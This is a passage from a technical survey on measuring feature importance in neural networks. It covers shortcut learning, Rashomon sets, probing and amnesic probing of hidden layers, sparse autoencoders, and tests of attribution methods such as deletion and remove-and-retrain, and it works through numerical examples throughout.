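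They tested this on coloured digits with a watermark at the edge, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. They estimated each rule's complexity from how quickly a network learned it in isolation, and measured reliance by permutation importance. The predicted sample sizes at which networks would switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones. More data moved networks from colour to shape in one scenario, but in another it moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were more predictive in training but took many examples to learn. So collecting more data from the same population can make a network less reliable on other populations.

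*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd sum. Features with more bits are harder to learn. In one test, five short features were each right 60% of the time and a longer one was always right. If the short features' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right 68% of the time, so the long feature has an accuracy importance of 0.32. With 8,000 training cases, both transformers and simple fully connected networks fitted the training data but had trouble using the long feature once it reached ten bits (14 when the short features had only two bits each). Transformers handled noisy features better than the fully connected networks did, but handled long features worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only reason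 for these differences.

The choice of optimiser also affects which predictive features a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that also identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, relied more on the pixel. With a brighter pixel, however, the networks trained with Muon were better at recognising digits without the pixel.

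Larger models don't reliably avoid shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194 models that combine images and text, and finds that their performance departs further from the usual scaling laws as the biases in the data become more complex.

### Many models that fit equally well

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest in the class. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose measuring how much each model in this set relies on a feature and reporting the smallest and largest values. They call this range model class reliance.

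Consider the correlated example again, where Y = X₁ + noise and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.9. The linear model b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ has an expected squared error that exceeds the minimum by

(1 − b₁)² + b₂² − 1.8(1 − b₁)b₂.

The Rashomon set contains all pairs of coefficients for which this is at most ε. Reliance in the table is the average squared change in the output from shuffling a feature, which is 2b₁² for X₁ and 2b₂² for X₂.

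| Tolerance ε | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 to 3.02 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 to 4.58 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.19 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 2 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the set includes the average of the two features, which relies on both equally. With a tolerance of 0.19, it includes 0.9x₂, which ignores X₁. The population importance of X₁ is also 0.19, because population importance is the extra error of the best model without the feature. If the class contains the oracles with and without X₁, the range reaches zero exactly when the tolerance reaches the population importance.

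A feature's population importance is greater than ε if the range stays above zero, and at most ε if the range includes zero. The upper end of the range gives no information about the population. In this example, it comes from the model 2x₁ − 0.9x₂, which gives X₁ too much weight and uses X₂ to cancel most of the resulting error.

Separate ranges also don't show that a model near the bottom of the range for X₁ must be near the top for X₂. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) describes the variable importance cloud, which keeps this information by plotting one point per model. The paper also shows how much the importance values depend on which types of model are considered. On one task, a neural network predicted perfectly, so a set drawn from several model types contained only that solution. A set restricted to decision trees contained models in which some features had negative importance.

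The feature ranking from a single model can differ greatly from the ranking across the set of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset, but 0.02 for the anneal dataset and −0.22 for the bank dataset. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best tree, tau rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, respectively.

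The set itself changes with the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), by Donnelly and colleagues, accounts for both kinds of variation:

1. Draw a new dataset from the original one with replacement.
2. Find all the near-optimal models for it.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each model.
4. Repeat many times and combine the results into one distribution, giving each dataset equal weight.

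*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that this gives much more stable results than scoring one model on one dataset. But a stable result isn't necessarily a population quantity. In the correlated example, unlimited data would remove the variation between datasets but not the variation within the Rashomon set. With ε = 0.05 and equal weight on every allowed pair of coefficients, the average reliance on X₂ is 0.13, although the oracle doesn't use it. As ε shrinks, the averages for X₁ and X₂ approach the oracle's permutation importances of 2 and 0, so the average for X₁ still doesn't match its population importance of 0.19. If the two features are exact copies, the variation within the Rashomon set remains however small ε gets.

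Donnelly and colleagues report that their method recovers true importance better than earlier ones, and *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse logistic regression. Across 1,000 saved models, the features with high reliance closely matched the ones that generated the data. Real data may lack a relevant feature, and every good model may then rely on a proxy for it. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses this problem.

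None of this transfers easily to deep networks. When Donnelly and colleagues published their method, researchers could compute full Rashomon sets only for decision trees, linear models and generalized linear models. Researchers can train a network several times from different random starts, but all the copies rely mainly on the same easily extracted features. A feature may therefore be important in every copy because of its availability rather than its population importance.

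### A hospital's mark on a chest X-ray

The population can also change after training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. Its population importance is therefore positive in the training population and zero in the deployment population.

Chest X-rays provide well-known cases. As *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) recounts, Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that pneumonia classifiers used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital took its images instead of signs of disease.

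An example with invented numbers shows how this affects each measure. Hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of X-rays, and each hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its images. At A, 40% of patients have pneumonia, and at B, 2% do. At both hospitals, a visible sign in the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. A network trained on the pooled images learns to combine the sign and the mark into the best possible prediction. A new hospital then buys both scanners and assigns patients to them at random. The table gives AUCs and differences between AUCs.

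| Population | Network | Lung sign alone | Population importance of the mark | Permutation importance of the mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B pooled (training) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hospital A only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| New hospital | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The AUC of 0.90 is correct for new patients from the pooled population, and a held-out test set from the two hospitals would confirm it. Within either hospital, where every image has the same mark, the network separates sick from healthy patients with an AUC of 0.80. At the new hospital, the network does worse than the lung sign alone because it ranks patients without the sign on A's type of scanner above patients with the sign on B's type.

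Permutation importance also depends on the population. The mark's permutation importance is zero at the new hospital, even though the mark ruins the network's predictions there. The mark is already random at that hospital, so shuffling it doesn't change the network's accuracy. An auditor with only local data would again have to measure the change in the output to see that the network uses the mark.

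### Changing how the network trains

If the developers know which hospital each image came from, they can weight the training cases so that pneumonia is equally common at both. In the example, each pneumonia case from B gets a weight of 10.5 and each one from A a weight of about 0.5. In the weighted data, the mark has no population importance, and the best prediction uses only the lung sign. However, weighting roughly halves the effective sample size, because a few patients from B count for so much.

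This works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified. *A²* (2026) notes that existing methods use group labels, several rounds of training, a language model to name the spurious features, or prompts that specify which object to look at. Its approach uses the attention of a pretrained network to isolate the main foreground object, which helps when the shortcut is in the background. Correcting a single layer is unlikely to work in general. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that early layers mostly add information about the shortcut, while deep layers mostly lose information about the core feature.

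Local sample weighting, the method in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, works without anyone having to identify the shortcut. It weights each case by the overall probability of the target feature's value, divided by the probability of that value given the other features. Suppose two yes-or-no features agree in 80% of cases, each value is equally common, and the outcome equals the first feature. Cases where the features agree get a weight of 0.625, and the rest get 2.5. Before weighting, the outcome is positive in 80% of cases where the second feature is "yes" and 20% where it is "no". After weighting, both figures are 50%, so the second feature no longer predicts the outcome. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size to 64% of the original. Stronger correlations reduce it further, so the method caps the largest weights to keep it above a chosen minimum.

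The weighting removes associations that a feature has only through other recorded features. It would not remove the hospital mark's association with pneumonia, because the mark predicts pneumonia in the pooled training data even among patients with the same lung sign.

In random forests, weighting can greatly change feature importance. In one simulation, the outcome was X₁ + X₂ plus noise. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.4, and an irrelevant feature, X₃, had a correlation of 0.8 with each. When the features are continuous, X₃ has a correlation of 0.96 with X₁ + X₂, compared with 0.84 for X₁ or X₂ alone, so a tree that chooses one feature at a time tends to choose X₃ first. Importance was scored on how well it separated relevant from irrelevant features, with 1 for a perfect ranking. With 5,000 cases and 100 features, weighting raised this score from 0.42 to 0.66 for continuous features and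 from 0.42 to nearly 1 for features with three possible values. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed.

For neural networks, the method works one mini-batch at a time (a mini-batch is the small set of cases used for one training step). It computes the average gradient for every input feature and picks one feature at random, favouring those with large gradients. It then draws a mini-batch using the weights that decorrelate this feature from the others. The tests used convolutional networks with about 4 million parameters and 1,000 features, seven of which affected the outcome. The results are averages over 100 simulated datasets. In each cell of the table, the first number is for standard training and the second for weighted training. The gap is the lowest importance of any relevant feature minus the highest importance of any irrelevant one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

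| How the outcome depends on the seven features | R² on ordinary test data | R² when features are independent | Gap in importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the features | 0.451, 0.439 | 0.409, 0.399 | 0.193, 0.213 |
| Sum of threshold effects | 0.452, 0.441 | 0.106, 0.068 | 0.293, 0.313 |
| Interactions between thresholds | 0.355, 0.366 | 0.128, 0.138 | 0.009, 0.064 |

The gap widened in all three cases, but standard training already ranked the relevant features almost perfectly, which left little to fix. Weighting slightly improved the predictions for interactions and slightly worsened them for the two sums. The researchers hadn't tuned the networks, which may partly explain the worse predictions.

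The second row also shows that a network can rely on features poorly even when their importance ranking is good. The seven relevant features had the highest gradients, yet R² fell from about 0.45 to 0.106 when the features became independent, and weighted training lowered it to 0.068. The networks probably still used irrelevant features that had been correlated with the relevant ones, or combined the relevant features wrongly once they stopped varying together.

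## Information present in a network's hidden layers and information it uses

The features so far have been inputs, such as pixels or blood tests, but a network also computes its own features. Each hidden layer turns an input x into a vector of numbers h(x), called activations, and the later layers compute the output from that vector. Researchers want to know whether these activations contain information that a person could name, such as the tense of a sentence, and whether the output depends on that information.

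The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property z from the activations h(x) while the network's weights stay fixed. The probe's accuracy on new cases estimates how well the activations predict z in a population of inputs. This is predictiveness again, with activations as the features and z as the outcome. The calculation doesn't use the later layers, so replacing them would not change the result. Suppose a hidden layer copies two independent inputs, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is h₁. A probe can predict x₂ perfectly, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

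Because the network computes h(x) from x, a hidden layer can't contain information that the input lacks. The oracle predictor of z would do at least as well with the raw input as with any hidden layer. When a small probe predicts z better from a hidden layer than from the input, z has become easier to extract.

### What the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe may score well mainly because of its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

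| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly anything. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to extract there.

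*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcut that concerns them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC was 0.28 higher than the control probes' in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B.

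Such controls can show that the information is in the activations, but not that the later layers use it, because the controls don't involve those layers.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built tasks in which a particular property couldn't help the network. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained one set of networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, and another set on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets for tense, using separate sentences.

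For a typical network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Most of this information came from pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that represented each word at the start of training. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% for both kinds of training, still better than guessing.

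In an artificial task, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, so its presence could not help with the task. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers did the main task equally well but kept less information about the c.

So a hidden layer can carry information that was useless in training. The outputs may still depend on that information. A network trained on past-tense sentences isn't penalised for treating present-tense sentences differently, because its training data contains none (or few, since the automatic tense labels agreed with an earlier set only 89% of the time). Testing whether the outputs depend on tense requires changing the activations and observing the output.

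### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations just before the word-prediction layer.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on, by projecting the activations onto the space where its weights have no effect.
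3. Repeat until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the word-prediction layer and measure the loss of accuracy.

As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
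| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. The probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet deleting the information about them did not lower the model's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

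They also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for the task. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because they compare raw accuracies. The probe for types of name has the highest accuracy in the table but beats guessing by only 7 points. If we subtract the accuracy of guessing from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish or rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a network doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can predict accurately.

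The first row has a different problem. Deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroys almost all the information in them, whichever directions are deleted. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE removes all the information that a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. In each cell, the first number is word accuracy after removing the property, and the second is the accuracy after removing random directions.

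| Property | Repeated probing | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 8.7%, 4.7% | 79.5%, 94.0% | 86.8%, 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6%, 4.9% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0%, 90.2% | 86.9%, 94.1% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

With repeated probing, random deletion did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three cases. With the gentler methods, deleting the property always did more damage than random deletion, but the estimated damage from deleting grammatical roles fell from more than 80 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

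A two-unit example shows why the methods differ. Let h₁ and h₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, let the property be z = h₂, and let the later layers return h₁. Repeated probing first deletes h₂. Another probe can still predict z from h₁, so the method also deletes h₁, and the output becomes constant. LEACE subtracts from each unit the part that z predicts, which leaves h₁ − 0.9h₂ in the first unit and 0 in the second. The output changes by 0.9h₂, a mean squared change of 0.81, although the later layers give h₂ no weight.

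Amnesic probing therefore resembles the observational Shapley value, which also gives credit to a feature that is only correlated with one the model uses. Elazar and colleagues check whether the method removed other information by adding the true labels back and retraining the prediction layer. In the example, adding z back repairs all of LEACE's damage, but after repeated probing it leaves an expected squared error of 0.19. Similarly, when grammatical roles were added back in BERT, accuracy reached about 97% after either gentle method but 87% after repeated probing. The check can show whether the method removed anything besides the property and what the property predicts. It can't show whether the later layers used the property itself or only a correlate, since LEACE passes the check in the example.

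### Where newer studies find the gap

*What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between available information and causal use well established. Recent experiments show more precisely where in a network this difference appears. Many use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another and records whether the output changes.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies patching to vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a weak probe score does not prove that a layer is irrelevant.

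In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a task where the needed information is known exactly. Their small transformers had to close nested brackets in the right order, so at each closing bracket they had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but deleting the probe's directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

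As with BERT's phrase boundaries, the networks may still have used information about depth before the point where the researchers deleted it. Other interventions in the paper indicate that the same directions help determine where the second layer's attention goes. The networks also had only two layers with one attention head each, and a task that depends on finding a single symbol may favour this result.

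Large language models can give a wrong answer while their activations still contain information about the right one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen the wrong candidate, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes how such a gap can arise during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states contained information about whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. In the smaller Pythia-1B, combining hidden states from early in training with the output layer from the end of training raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%, though the gain depended on how the two stages were aligned.

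### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe needs someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list of candidates. It approximates each activation vector as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ,

where the directions d are the same for every input and only a few of the coefficients a are non-zero at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature, and there are usually many more of them than the layer has dimensions. People then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.

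The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not involve the network's output or later layers. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the method is therefore likely to find "features of the activations, not features of the model", meaning patterns in the activations' statistics that the network may not use in its computations.

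Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the method on networks with random weights. They trained autoencoders on four versions of each of several Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained model, the model before training, and two versions of the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. One of these two kept the trained vectors for the input tokens (words or pieces of words). As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so no token had a consistent vector.

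For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a larger language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts showed where the feature was active. The AUC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control was close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions with broadly similar accuracy. For the smallest models, the random versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones.

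One reason may be that text already consists of sparse features, since most words are absent from any given sentence. If the input to a layer is x = Ds, where s has few non-zero entries, multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)s. The result has the same sparse features in new directions, even if W is random. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser.

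The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". Those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and one responded to phrases about economic development. Some of the trained model's features were active on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions, and the random networks lacked such features.

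This supports the main reply to the experiment, which is that single-word features are the easiest to describe, so similar average scores don't mean that the autoencoders found the same things. Heap and colleagues agree that autoencoders may capture learned computation, and note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers found a clear difference in scores. The reply defends the autoencoders, but not the use of average scores to judge them. A feature that also appears in a random network describes the text as passed through the architecture, while one that appears only after training reflects something learned, though later layers may not use it.

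Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed part of it at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest on real language models. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single features had to predict known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's factual answers. So even intervening on the network didn't distinguish the restricted autoencoders from ordinary ones. However, the directions kept close to random starting points needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with them. Each direction could therefore have a learned component 0.6 times as long as the direction itself, so that version was far from fully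 random.

They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

On real networks, different autoencoders also give different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features, so the data don't determine a single answer, as with the three thermometer models.

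To find out what a feature does, researchers can change its coefficient and watch the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well its associated words match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well those words match its effect on the generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model towards a topic, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to it. A feature's effect can also be broader than its label suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that a feature tied to a fact can shift several aspects of the output at once, so steering with it may also change related answers.

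### Activations that no input produces

The comparison between hidden activations and input features fails because the network produces the activations. The relationship between age and blood pressure does not depend on which model someone trains on them. Retraining a network changes its hidden features, so they have population importance only for a particular set of weights.

Intervening on a hidden layer also differs from intervening on an input, because deleting a direction from the layer can create activations that no input would produce. The network's response to those activations matters only to people who plan to edit its activations directly. Shuffling an input column can create strange records too, such as a pregnant man, but someone could enter that record into the model, and a broken sensor could produce one just as strange.

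Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, r) with that of (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough patches of this kind will leave any region except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, moved activations in real networks away from their natural distribution.

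Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden vector h by W and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the later computation doesn't change. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose that two hidden units are always equal and that the later layers return h₂ + 5 × max(0, h₂ − h₁ − 1). For every real input, the second term is 0 and the output is h₂. If an experimenter sets h₁ to 0 when h₂ is 2, the output jumps from 2 to 7. The experimenter would conclude that the network relies heavily on h₁, but the jump comes entirely from a term that is always 0 in normal use.

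Deleting random directions, as in amnesic probing, is only a partial safeguard. It shows how much damage a deletion of that size does on average, but deleting a particular direction could still activate a normally inactive part of the network. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate at producing the predicted behaviour. They call it an initial solution because it reduces both harmless and harmful shifts without identifying which ones had affected the result.

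## Tests of attribution methods and the answer they assume

Researchers test attribution methods for input features by deleting the pixels or words with the highest scores and checking that the model's output changes. In other tests, they retrain the network, randomise its weights, or use artificial data with planted informative features. These tests assume different right answers, so the same scores for the same model can pass one test and fail another.

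### Deleting features from a fixed model

A deletion test, also called pixel flipping, replaces an image's pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the predicted probability of the original class. *Learn to Rank* (2026) defines the score as the area under the curve of that probability, and lower is better. An insertion test adds the pixels with the highest attribution to a blank image, and a larger area is better. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes.

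The model stays fixed, so the right answer is model importance, specifically the kind that ablation measures. Methods that measure the same thing as the test have an advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory get the best possible score when the test records changes in probability. Sarpong and Commey describe another test, which checks whether a method's attribution scores add up to the change in the output. Any method with the completeness property passes it automatically.

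The replacement value also affects which method scores best. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 5. Gradient times input, which ranks x₂ first, therefore scores better than the plain gradient, which ranks x₁ first. If the test instead adds the same noise to each feature in turn, the output changes by 3 times the noise for x₁ and by the noise itself for x₂, so the plain gradient scores better.

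*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives general results of this kind for linear models. It also compares more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, using over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Rankings on the insertion test were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the network's normal inputs. None of the existing replacements tested both removed information well and kept the images realistic.

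Even with an agreed replacement for deleted features, tests on a fixed model can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight tests in a common form and shows that some rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5x₃ and all three features equal 1, so the output is 1.5. One test, comprehensiveness, deletes the feature that an explanation names. Deleting x₁ doesn't change the output, because x₂ still gives the same maximum, but deleting x₃ lowers it by 0.5. Another test, sufficiency, deletes every other feature. The output is then 1 with x₁ alone and 0.5 with x₃ alone. Comprehensiveness therefore favours the explanation that names x₃, and sufficiency favours the one that names x₁. Both tests describe the function correctly, but comprehensiveness measures whether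 the feature is necessary for the output, and sufficiency measures how much of the output the feature can produce by itself.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such choices should depend on what an explanation will be used for. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and official guidance requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement makes model importance the relevant quantity, but it doesn't determine how to measure that importance.

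Haufe and colleagues object that deletion tests give higher scores to methods that credit suppressors. In their Example B, deleting the suppressor X₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method that highlights X₂ looks faithful. This is a good objection to using deletion scores as evidence that the highlighted features are informative about the outcome. But if the question is what the model uses, the higher score is correct, because f = x₁ + x₂ depends on X₂. Haufe and colleagues themselves write that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses.

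### Removing features and training again

Deleting a patch also makes an image look strange, which alone might change the model's output. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

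Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), became the best-known test of this type. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with each attribution method, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A better method should reduce accuracy more. On all three datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. Two methods that combine the attribution maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random.

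This test measures refit importance, so it can fail a method that describes the original model correctly. Suppose two identical thermometers give x₁ and x₂, and a humidity sensor gives x₃, which is independent of both. Each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = x₁ + 0.5x₃. The trained model is f = x₁ + 0.5x₃, so it relies most on x₁, less on x₃, and not at all on x₂. The table shows the rise in expected squared error.

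| Features removed | Fixed model, features set to 0 | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A correct description of the model ranks x₁ first and x₃ second. This ranking gets the best score in the deletion test, whether one feature is removed or two. After retraining, the same ranking ties for the worst score in both cases.

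Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed. They therefore recommend testing several levels of removal, but in the example the correct ranking still does badly when this is done.

They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the outcome. Without retraining, removing features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, quickly lowered accuracy, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy fell only once removal reached the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. However, their formula adds strong shared noise to all 16 features. The 12 uninformative features are therefore suppressors, and the least-squares model gives them weight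 to cancel the noise. The original model did need these features, as the test without retraining indicated, even though a retrained model could do without them, as ROAR showed.

Common methods may also have done poorly on images because of how ROAR treats negative scores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that ROAR removes the features with the highest scores and leaves those with large negative scores, which are often evidence for another class. The retrained network can learn to recognise the right class from what remains. When they ranked features by the size of the score, regardless of sign, removing the top 90% according to integrated gradients left accuracy 6% lower than random removal did. Hooker and colleagues had seen a similar effect when squaring the scores moved the basic methods from worse than random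 to slightly better.

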